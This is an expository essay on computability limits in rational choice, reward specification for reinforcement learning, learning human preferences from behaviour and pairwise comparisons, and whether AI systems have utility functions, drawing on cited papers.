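An algorithm that can find the best option may still take longer than the age of the universe to do so. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which utility functions an agent can maximise in a reasonable amount of time.

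Camara's agent makes many decisions at once, such as how much to buy of each product in a shop or which assets to invest in. Each decision is a choice between a few lotteries, and utility depends on all the results together. A menu of 100 decisions with two lotteries each fits on a few pages but contains 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Camara calls choice tractable if a Turing machine can make it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. An agent is rational if it maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function on every menu.

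Suppose the agent collects different kinds of fruit but can eat only one piece before the rest spoil. Its utility is 1 if it gets any fruit and 0 if it gets none. Maximising its expected utility is as hard as solving a well-known puzzle that starts with a list of conditions, each involving two letters, such as "A is true or B is false". The solver decides which letters are true and which are false so that as many conditions as possible hold.

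We can turn any such puzzle into a menu. One of the conditions is drawn at random, and for each letter, the agent chooses between two tickets. The "true" ticket gives a piece of fruit if making the letter true would satisfy the drawn condition, and the "false" ticket gives one if making it false would. The agent gets at least one piece exactly when its choices satisfy the drawn condition, so its expected utility is the fraction of conditions satisfied. An agent that always maximised expected utility would therefore solve every such puzzle.

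A fast algorithm for all these puzzles would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture called P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Camara's hardness results therefore depend on unproved assumptions, unlike the uncomputability results above.

Camara extends the argument to every utility function that treats all decisions alike. If P ≠ NP, a rational and tractable agent of this kind must have an additive utility function, the sum of a separate utility for each decision. The agent can then make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income must be risk-neutral, because any other attitude to risk would link the decisions.

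Without symmetry, some decisions can be linked. We can show these links in a graph with a dot for each decision. Two dots are joined if we can't write the utility function as a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first decision and one that ignores the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to each other, that we can get by deleting dots and merging joined ones. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

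In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses where to live and what to buy. Petrol is more useful in Los Angeles and snow boots in Chicago. Each product's usefulness depends on the city but not on the other purchases, so the Hadwiger number stays at 2 however many products there are. The person can find the best purchases for each city separately, then compare the cities.

Camara proves that a rational and tractable agent must have a Hadwiger separable utility function. The proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, one about algorithms that can also use a limited amount of information prepared in advance for each length of menu. Conversely, if an agent with such information can compute a Hadwiger separable utility function efficiently, it can also maximise it efficiently when it can make each decision independently. The 2026 paper *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*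 cites Camara's work as showing how separable structure can make choice tractable again.

### Obeying the axioms at a price

An agent whose original utility function is not Hadwiger separable could still obey the axioms by maximising a simpler one. Camara shows that this can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an investor's original utility is the square root of total income from 98 assets, and there are 100 equally likely states of the world. For each asset, the investor chooses between two versions. One pays $1 in a state unique to that asset, and the other pays $1 in each of the last two states.

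An investor with an additive utility function that increases with money always chooses the second version, because it pays twice as often. All 98 assets then pay in the same two states, so the expected original utility is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. Always choosing the first version would give 0.98. With 9,998 assets and 10,000 states, the additive investor gets about 2% of the expected original utility that the first version would give.

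Hadwiger separable functions do no better in the long run, because they are additive over a large enough group of decisions for Camara to build a similar menu. So for this original utility function and many others, the fraction of the best result that a rational and tractable agent can guarantee shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes another unproved strengthening of P ≠ NP.

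A simple rule that breaks the axioms does much better. The investor considers the assets in order and chooses the best version of each, given the choices already made and assuming that all later assets will pay nothing. In the example, the investor takes the second version of the first asset. After that, another payment in the last two states adds less than a payment in a new state, so the investor takes the first version of every other asset. This gives an expected utility of 0.99, the best possible here. Camara proves that the rule achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility whenever more is never worse and returns diminish.

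The rule gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, just as the hospital gave years of life priority over money, so both violate the continuity axiom. Camara also shows that an agent can improve on any tractable method of obeying the axioms by running it alongside the simple rule and taking whichever result has the higher original utility. For the original utility functions the theorem covers, this combination never does worse than the first method, sometimes does better, and guarantees at least half the utility of the best result.

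These results concern menus of unlimited length, because a large enough table could store the best choices for any finite collection of menus. Camara contrasts these results with 2011 work by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman, who showed that if any utility function can explain a finite record of a consumer's purchases, a tractable one can.

In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara answers the objection that the hardest menus may be rare. An algorithm that picks the best option on 99% of menus and a worse one on the rest can be tractable. But it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. Camara therefore argues that economists need a more flexible definition of rationality.

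## What does computability rule out when people specify rewards?

Designers can give an AI system a goal that no algorithm can score, even when a simple program computes the reward at every step. This happens when the goal has no deadline. Adding a deadline or giving later rewards less weight makes the score computable, but also changes the goal.

### Rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a number called a reward. The designer chooses the rewards, and the agent learns by trial and error to make their total, the return, as large as it can. An endless series of rewards may have an infinite total, so designers usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as one now.

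A reward is computable if the designer writes it as a program that always returns a number. The discounted return is then computable too, as long as the rewards have a known bound. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and we want to know the return to within 0.01. If we count only the first H rewards, we miss at most

0.99ᴴ + 0.99ᴴ⁺¹ + 0.99ᴴ⁺² + … = 0.99ᴴ/(1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99ᴴ.

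This is less than 0.01 when H is 917, so the first 917 steps are enough. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 229 more steps.

An algorithm can also compute an agent's expected score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for interactions of a fixed length, when programs supply the environment's probabilities and the rewards as exact fractions and the agent's computing time at each step is limited. Without that limit, the agent might never act. The algorithm goes through the finite tree of possible histories and adds up their rewards, weighted by probability. If the probabilities or rewards can be any computable real numbers, the algorithm can still approximate the score, but it can't always decide whether one agent scores strictly higher than another.

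### Goals with no deadline

Suppose a space agency wants a probe to reach a comet and doesn't mind when. It can set a reward of 1 for the month the probe arrives and 0 for every other month, with no discount. A simple program can compute this reward. But the return is 1 if the probe ever arrives and 0 otherwise. No algorithm can compute that from the probe's history, just as none could compute whether the astronomer ever receives a signal.

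Researchers often write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives three examples from standard control problems. A cart must always keep a pole upright, a car must eventually reach its goal, and a pendulum must eventually swing up and stay up. For each of these goals, no algorithm can compute from an endless history whether the agent has achieved it. For the pendulum, even an algorithm that can revise its guess forever may never settle on the right answer.

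If the environment has finitely many states and we know its probabilities as exact fractions, an algorithm can still compute the highest possible probability of ever reaching a goal. But in reinforcement learning, the agent usually has to learn those probabilities from experience.

### What an agent can learn from finitely many trials

An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with any required accuracy and confidence. The number of trials it needs may depend on the accuracy, the confidence and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that a temporal-logic goal is PAC-learnable exactly when it has a deadline, meaning that one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether the agent has met it.

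To see why, imagine a room with a red lever and a blue lever. Pulling a lever usually does nothing. In one environment, each pull of the red lever has probability p of sending the agent to its goal, and each pull of the blue lever has probability p of trapping it permanently. In another environment, the levers' effects are swapped. An agent that keeps pulling the correct lever is certain to reach the goal eventually, however small p is.

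Until a pull has some effect, the agent can only guess which lever is correct. The chance that N practice pulls all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and half of that must be at most 0.1 for the agent to choose correctly with 90% confidence. This takes at least 1,609 pulls if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of pulls is enough for every environment.

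The cause is a discontinuity at p = 0, because the correct lever eventually works with probability 1 if p is positive and probability 0 if p is zero. An estimate of p that doesn't rule out zero therefore can't determine the lever's value. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on a similar environment, the number of samples needed rose steeply as they reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001.

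Computable objectives avoid this problem. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that every computable objective is PAC-learnable when there are finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm first finds a number of steps H that determines the score to the required accuracy. To do this, it runs the program for the objective on every possible history of length H, and increases H if the program ever reads past step H. It then ignores all later steps and uses an existing method for learning tasks of fixed length.

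The theorem covers discounted returns, discounted rewards that depend on past events through a finite memory, and a version of temporal logic in which each "eventually" operator expires at a random time.

An uncomputable objective can occasionally be learnable. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent's history is an endless string of a's and b's, and the agent scores 1 unless the string is exactly abaabaaab…, with ever longer runs of a's. The score is discontinuous at that string, so no algorithm computes it. But in a finite environment, a policy without memory has no chance of producing that string, so any such policy is optimal and the agent has nothing to learn.

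### Learning with more knowledge or weaker guarantees

Some algorithms can learn to achieve goals that have no deadline because they start with information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that need to know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability of any possible transition. Suppose the agent knows that every possible result of pulling a lever has a probability of at least 1%. If it pulls the lever 459 times without reaching the trap, it can conclude with 99% confidence that this lever never leads there. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning to identify which transitions exist.

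Another approach drops the requirement to know when learning has succeeded. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) translate temporal-logic goals into rewards that the agent averages over an infinite future. One such goal is for a car to visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward that depends only on the current step can't express this, because one visit can leave the long-run average the same as no visits. But a program that records whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more can give a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise. Le and colleagues prove that an agent can learn optimal policies for all these temporal-logic goals in the limit.

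*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) strengthens this result for goals of eventually reaching some state. At stage k, its algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, and looks for a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The assumption is correct from some stage on. The algorithm considers only finitely many policies in a finite environment, so 2⁻ᵏ eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. Once both conditions hold, any stage that doesn't fail produces an exactly optimal policy.

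The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. The agent therefore always has an optimal policy from some stage on, but, as with limit computation, it can't tell when it has reached that stage.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out for which preferences this is true. They consider preferences between gambles over finite histories, where each step consists of an observation and an action, each from a finite set.

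If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u on histories represents them. We could then define each step's reward as the resulting change in u, but that change might depend on everything that happened before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, each kind of step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t).

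Gambles make "strength of preference" precise. If γ(t) = 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of "t, then A" or "B" and an even chance of "t, then B" or "A". For other values, the first history in each gamble has probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) instead of 1/2. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some expected-utility function u, reward r and discount γ represent them with u = 0 for the empty history and

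u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

The discount in this formula can vary from step to step, so the formula can express some goals that have no deadline. For the comet probe, let r = 1 and γ = 0 for the step on which it arrives, and r = 0 and γ = 1 for every other step. A history then has utility 1 if the probe has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, however long the trip took. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if it does at least as well at every history length from some point on. Comparing two policies can therefore involve infinitely many lengths, even though the reward is a short table.

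None of the five axioms requires anything to be computable. An agent that doesn't discount, and that values one kind of step at 1 and another at the uncomputable number h, satisfies all five. But no program can compute its reward, just as no program could compute the traveller's utility for Bangkok.

If an algorithm can confirm all the agent's strict preferences, however, a computable reward exists. Calibration by thirds gives the utility of every history of one or two steps. If s is any step with a nonzero reward, γ(t) is (u(t followed by s) − r(t))/r(s). Bowling and colleagues give their own algorithm for constructing the reward, but it relies on being told whether each option is better than, worse than or tied with a gamble, and there may be no algorithm that can recognise the ties. They also say that a reward based on the whole history may be uncomputable for a bounded agent, but their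 reason is the memory it would need.

Some simple tasks fail the fifth axiom even though a program could easily check them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that rewards based only on the latest step can't express every task. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent alternates between two rooms and must press a different button in each. If such a reward makes red then blue and blue then red both optimal, both buttons are optimal in each room, so pressing red every time is optimal too. A reward that also depends on the previous button pressed can express this task.

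### Scoring policies by the evidence they gather

Designers sometimes encourage an agent to explore, for example by rewarding it for observations it finds surprising. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether the policies that maximise such rewards gather the most useful evidence. They also prove that no algorithm can compute certain scores for exploration, even when there are only two possible worlds, both extremely simple.

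An agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. Policy A is at least as informative as policy B if, for every number of steps n and every allowed error, some rule turns a long enough history from A into an imitation of B's first n steps. A can take as many steps as it needs. The rule may use random numbers, but it can't depend on which world is the real one. In every possible world, the probabilities of the imitated histories must be within the allowed error of the probabilities B would produce.

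In the theorem's setup, the agent can wait or reveal at each step. Waiting always returns 0, while revealing returns 0 in one world and 1 in the other. Let R be the policy that reveals at the first step and then waits forever, and let W be the policy that only waits.

R is strictly more informative than W. Anyone can imitate W's history by writing down a row of waits and zeros. But W's history is the same in both worlds, so any rule for imitating R's history from it must produce 0 and 1 with the same probabilities in both. The imitated answer is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

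Take any program p and define a policy that, at step t, runs p for t steps. It reveals once, when it first finds that p has halted, and waits at every other step. It always chooses its next action in finite time, whether or not p halts. If p never halts, the policy does exactly what W does. If p halts, the policy eventually reveals which world it is in. It is then exactly as informative as R, because either policy's history shows which world it is in, and we can reconstruct the other's history by filling in its waits and zeros.

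Suppose a score never ranks a more informative policy below a less informative one, and ranks R above W. Equally informative policies must then have equal scores, so the policy built from p has R's score if p halts and W's score if it doesn't. An algorithm that could approximate the score of every computable policy to any requested accuracy could tell these two scores apart, which would solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, because the halting problem is undecidable.

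The theorem doesn't prevent an agent from acting well, since revealing at once is a best policy here. Viteri and colleagues point out that an algorithm may still be able to choose good policies from a restricted set. But it can't evaluate every policy that someone might submit.

An algorithm may also be able to compute lower bounds on a policy's score. One suitable score is the probability that the policy ever reveals. An algorithm can compute the probability that the policy reveals within n steps, which rises towards the score as n grows. The algorithm can therefore confirm that a policy is better than W whenever this is true, but it can't confirm every case in which a policy falls short of R.

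Viteri and colleagues construct a more general score from a list of target policies. They take a weighted average of how badly the agent's history imitates each policy and subtract it from 1. These errors never increase as the history gets longer. In the two-world example, an algorithm can compute the errors for histories of any given length, so this score also has lower bounds that converge to it.

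### What a deadline or a discount changes

A designer could make the score computable by requiring the agent to reveal within 1,000 steps, or by giving a score of 0.99ᵏ for revealing at step k. Neither score matches the comparison of evidence. With the deadline, a policy that reveals at step 1,001 scores no better than W, although it is as informative as R. With the discount, two equally informative policies get different scores if one reveals later than the other.

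That is reasonable if the designer cares about delay, but otherwise it can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the comet probe can take a slow route that is certain to get it there in month 100, or a fast route that has a 60% chance of getting it there in month 10 and otherwise destroys it.

| How the agency scores arrival | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for arriving at any time | 1 | 0.6 |
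| 1 for arriving by month 50 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.99ᵏ for arriving in month k | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The agency wants the slow route, but the deadline and the discount both favour the fast one. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 fixes this case, because the slow route then scores 0.90 and the fast one 0.59. But if the slow route took 1,000 months, its score would fall to 0.37 and the probe would again take the fast route. Yang and colleagues note that, for some existing methods, a setting close enough to the limit gives an optimal policy for the original goal, but how close it must be depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no general translation of such goals into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal policies.

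Discounting or a deadline can change a goal of avoiding something forever even more. Suppose the agency wants the probe never to crash into a moon and gives a penalty of 0.99ᵏ for a crash in month k. One plan has a 1% chance of a crash in the first month and no risk afterwards. Another is certain to crash in month 500. The expected penalties are about 0.0099 and 0.0066, so the probe would choose the certain crash. With a deadline of 400 months and no discount, the second plan would get a perfect score because its crash comes after the deadline.

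Removing a discount can also eliminate a preference that the designer wants. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can inspect a machine at startup to learn whether its alarm will ever ring, or just listen. The reward is the information the agent gains about whether and when the alarm will ring. With any discount factor below 1, inspecting is best. Without a discount, every policy has the same expected total of two bits, because the expected remaining uncertainty shrinks to zero as the agent listens. The agent then has no reason to inspect, even though no finite period of silence can establish that the alarm will never ring.

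A deadline does little harm if the designer knows a date after which the probe has almost no chance of arriving for the first time, whatever policy it follows. But finding such a date requires knowledge of the environment that a learning agent may not have.

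## Can a machine learn preferences that no computable utility function captures?

A machine can learn some uncomputable preferences in the limit, which means that its guess about each option eventually becomes right, though it can't always tell when. But no machine can learn every preference that has a computable utility function. A separate problem is that very different preferences can produce exactly the same human answers, and then a machine can't tell them apart, however much computing power it has.

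### Finite records and unlimited questions

Every finite, consistent record of an agent's preferences has a computable utility function that fits it. Richter and Wong proved this for records of a shopper's purchases. So no finite record can show that an agent's preferences have no computable utility function.

Even an endless record of an agent's preferences may not show that no computable utility function captures them. If the agent that cares only whether programs halt reports just its strict preferences, the impatient agent's computable utility function fits them all. Only a reported tie between two programs that halt at different times would conflict with that function.

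A designer can therefore restrict a learning system to computable utility functions, and it will still be able to fit any consistent record. But a function that fits the record may predict the next answer badly, because for any program outside the record, some computable functions that fit the record rank it above an endless loop and others don't. Any algorithm that predicts which programs this agent prefers to an endless loop will be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a table could correct them, and the corrected algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

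If the machine can ask the agent any question at any time, it doesn't have to predict the answers, just as the scientist could measure the traveller's uncomputable utility by asking her about gambles. Prediction matters when the machine must act on options it hasn't asked about. If an algorithm could imitate the process that produces a person's answers, some program gives all of them, and the machine might be able to find that program from enough examples.

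### A utility function that defeats a given learner

Suppose each option on a numbered list has utility 0 or 1. A learner goes through the list in order, predicting each option's utility and then seeing the actual value before moving to the next. The learner can be any program that always makes its prediction in finite time.

For any such learner, there is a computable utility function that it gets wrong every time. We give option 1 the utility that the learner doesn't predict. We then show the learner that utility, give option 2 the opposite of its next prediction, and continue down the list. To compute the utility of option 100, we run the learner 100 times and reverse each prediction.

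For example, a learner might first predict 0 and then repeat the last utility it saw. The function 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on defeats it. A better learner would recognise the alternation, but a different function would defeat that learner.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. It also works against learners that give probabilities. At each step, we search for a value that the learner gives a probability below 0.6 and make it the next utility. At least one of the two values qualifies, and an algorithm can confirm it. (A threshold of exactly 1/2 could leave the search stuck on a tie.) The learner's probability for the first ten utilities together is then below 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and its probability for the whole function is zero. So no computable prior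 (the probabilities a learner starts with) can give every computable utility function a positive probability.

The function that defeats a simple learner is also simple, because its program is the learner's program plus a short instruction to reverse the output. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg uses this to show that if a learner can learn every function with a program of up to n bits, its own program must be at least about n bits long.

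Learners of roughly that length do exist. Legg's construction stores m, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce values forever. To predict the kth value, the learner runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until m of them have produced k values, then follows one that agrees with everything seen so far. For large enough k, only the m programs that run forever get that far, and the values already seen rule out the wrong ones. But someone has to supply m, because no algorithm can compute it from n. If one could, a short program could build the learner for any n, which would contradict the lower bound on the learner's length.

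### Gold's theorem

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proposed a different learning task, called identification in the limit. After each new value, the learner guesses a program for the whole function. It succeeds if, from some point on, it keeps making the same correct guess. It doesn't have to detect that it has succeeded, and its earlier guesses can be programs that never produce an answer.

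Gold proved that no learner can do this for every computable function that has a value for every input. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) starts from this result. Reversing the learner's predictions isn't enough to prove Gold's result, because we might wait forever for a faulty guess to predict something. The survey *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives a proof that avoids the wait.

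Suppose some learner could identify every such function. If all the remaining options had utility 0, the function would be computable, so the learner would eventually guess a correct program for it, and that program would output a utility for the next option. We can therefore search for a number of zeros after which the learner's guess outputs a utility for the next option. We assign that many zeros, give the next option the opposite of the utility the guess outputs, and repeat the search. Every search ends, so the function we build is computable. But the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses about it, so it never settles on a correct program.

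*Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) explains the underlying obstacle, which is that no algorithm can separate programs that always produce an output from those that don't. Nor can any algorithm list exactly the programs that compute a utility for every option. Given such a list, we could compute a function whose value for the nth option differs from the nth program's. That function would differ from every program on the list, so the list would be incomplete.

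Learning would be easy with such a list, because the learner could always guess the first program that matched the utilities seen so far. Every wrong program would eventually fail to match some observation, so the learner would reach a correct one and stay there.

This method works for many smaller classes of functions, such as the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Papazov and Flammarion show that a learner can also identify every function computable in polynomial time. It can identify every computable function if each observation comes with a rough upper bound on how long the value took to compute, because it can then reject programs that are too slow.

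Gold's theorem is therefore a weak excuse for failing to learn what a particular person wants. If we know a limit on how long the person would take to answer a question of any given length, we can list every program, each with a timer that makes it output 0 when time runs out. The list includes a program that gives the person's answers, as long as the timers allow for the extra time needed to imitate them. The practical obstacle is speed, because searching such a list would take far too long.

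### Priors over utility functions

A designer might want a learner to start with a prior over all computable utility functions and update it as answers arrive. Sterkenburg shows that this would work very well if someone could carry out the calculation. Suppose the true function starts with a weight of 1/1,000. Each time the learner gives the correct utility a probability of 1/2 or less, the combined probability of everything it has seen falls by at least half. But that probability can't fall below 1/1,000, because the true function alone contributes that much. So the learner can make at most nine such mistakes, however long the list of options is.

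Computable learners see the same data as any other learner, so they fail here because of a limit on computation. No algorithm can list all and only the programs that always answer, so designers must either leave out some computable functions, for example by setting a time limit, or include programs that might never answer. Including such programs, as AIXI does, makes the learner's predictions only limit computable.

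### Judgements after unlimited reflection

Some philosophers think a person's real values are what they would approve of after ideal reflection. Such judgements might be only limit computable. Suppose a safety engineer reviews control programs for a power plant. She provisionally approves each program, then simulates it one step at a time and withdraws her approval if it halts, because halting would leave the plant unattended. Her verdict on a program therefore changes at most once. In the limit, she approves exactly the programs that never halt, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

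A machine could learn the engineer's final verdicts in the limit by imitating her. It would provisionally approve each program, simulate it, and reject it if the simulation halted. It could certify its rejections as final, but not all of its approvals. If it eventually marked every final verdict as final, and never did so wrongly, we could compute the verdicts by waiting for the marks, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to any uncomputable judgements that a learner approaches in the limit.

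A fixed schedule for reflection wouldn't solve the problem either. If an algorithm could calculate a long enough waiting time for each control program, the verdict after that time would be final, so the final verdicts would again be computable.

A learner can also be unable to certify its success because it lacks data. Suppose we know that at most one option on an endless list has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. Every such function is easy to compute, and a learner will identify it by guessing "all zeros" until it sees a 1. But after a million zeros, the next option could still have utility 1. Zeugmann and Zilles give a general theorem of this kind, due to Lindner. If a class contains a function f and, for every n, a different function that agrees with f on the first n options, then no learner can identify every function in the class and also know when it has done so.

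More computing power wouldn't help with the list of zeros, because the missing information is in options the learner hasn't seen. For the engineer's verdicts, the machine has all the relevant data from the start, in the text of the control program, so with an oracle for the halting problem it could give her final verdict at once.

A system that has to act can't wait for its guesses to settle. Sterkenburg makes this point about limit-computable predictions, and it applies equally to values. The system needs a rule for when to act on its current guess, and a machine can only follow a rule that an algorithm can carry out. The verdicts it acts on are therefore computable, so they must differ from the engineer's final verdicts for infinitely many programs.

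The designer can still choose which mistakes the system makes. If leaving the plant unattended would be a disaster, the system could approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program never halts. As long as the proofs are sound, it will never approve a program that the engineer would finally reject, but it will turn down some that she would approve. The problem is harder if she can change her mind many times on reflection, because a provisional rejection might not be final either.

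An oracle for the halting problem would let a machine compute any single person's limit-computable judgements, but not learn everyone's. Sterkenburg points out that the opposite-prediction argument still applies, because for any learner that uses the oracle, some limit-computable judgements are the opposite of what it predicts.

### When behaviour does not determine preferences

We have assumed so far that the answers always match the preferences. But real people forget things, give in to habits and make mistakes, so a machine has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

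Consider a man who buys cigarettes every day. Each of these explanations predicts exactly what he does.

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Smoking | He picks what he values most |
| His health | He gives in to habit |
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine |
| Not smoking | He picks what he values least |

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. The machine in this theorem already knows how the person would act in every situation, so it can learn nothing from further observation.

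Preferring simple explanations does not let the machine rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Together these determine the person's behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than it. In one, the person values nothing and follows a routine. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do at each moment. Any explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that fits the behaviour equally well, in which the person has the opposite values and always acts as if those values were reversed.

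This part of the argument is less formal than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible explanation would be the shortest in some languages, but argue that no reasonable language would make it so.

These results arise because the machine lacks an assumption that links behaviour to values, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They don't depend on the halting problem. The length of the shortest program is uncomputable, but the argument would still hold if an oracle supplied it. People seem to share many normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. A machine that started with the same assumptions could rule out the absurd explanations, though it couldn't have learned those assumptions from behaviour alone.

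Some learning methods build in assumptions of this kind. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes one model for people who can't tell apart options of nearly equal utility, and another for people with several conflicting utility functions.

### What pairwise comparisons leave open

Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses is better. They usually analyse these judgements with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and assumes the difference between two scores determines the odds of preferring one to the other. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

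When the real odds don't multiply in this way, no scores fit them exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual training method then finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which questions the developer asked.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model can get a ranking wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is truly the best of three responses and C is the worst. B is obviously better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. About 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. If people compare each pair equally often, the model gives B the highest score because B beats C so often. More answers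 in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

In Xing's model, each choice between two responses depends on how much better one is, how much attention people give to the difference, and their default habits, such as favouring longer responses. Any values fit the data if we can choose habits to match, much as any reward function fits a person's behaviour with a suitable planner. If we assume that people have no such habits, the majority choice shows which response in a pair is better, but not by how much.

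Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different chatbots' answers, and found that the odds differed by more than chance would explain from those any set of scores allows. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could disagreement between voters.

Pairwise comparisons can also hide disagreement completely. Suppose half of the people asked rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The same would happen if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone answered at random. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues proved that pairwise answers can't in general identify such a mixture, and that identifying it requires people to rank at least three responses at a time.

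Forced choices can also hide gaps in one person's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that data collectors often make people choose between options they find incomparable. People may use a secondary criterion or pick at random, and a learner will treat the result as a preference. In simulations, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that letting people report indecision made learning much faster, but it also describes priorities that such comparisons can't identify.

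People's choices also mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Someone who always chooses more money may want only what it buys, and a machine that learned to value money itself might never spend any. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where even slightly confusing means with ends leads a standard learning method to a very bad policy.

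Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve these problems. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions, any procedure that uses only those records must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are. An experiment or a reliable statement from the person could distinguish the worlds. The smoker, for example, could say that he wants to quit. But his statement is also behavior, so the machine still needs a basis for treating his words as better evidence of his values than his purchases.

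## Will capable AI systems have a utility function?

Any AI system that always chooses its next action in finite time acts as if it were maximising some computable utility function. But this is true even of a system that does nothing, so it doesn't help predict what a capable system will do. Whether capable systems will have utility functions in a more useful sense depends largely on whether their preferences will be complete, and no theorem guarantees that they will be.

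### Four meanings of "has a utility function"

The statement that an AI system has a utility function can mean at least four things:

1. Its behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Its behaviour maximises some computable utility function.
3. A simple utility function, worked out from some of its choices, predicts the others.
4. The system stores or calculates utilities and uses them to choose.

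To see how the last two differ, imagine two chess programs. One scores each position it could reach and moves to the one with the highest score. The other looks up its moves in an enormous table of the first program's moves. You could use the same scores to predict both programs' moves, but only the first program calculates them.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives a human example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Robert runs a hospital and wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit a price of $590,000, though he may never have thought of either number.

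### A utility function for every program

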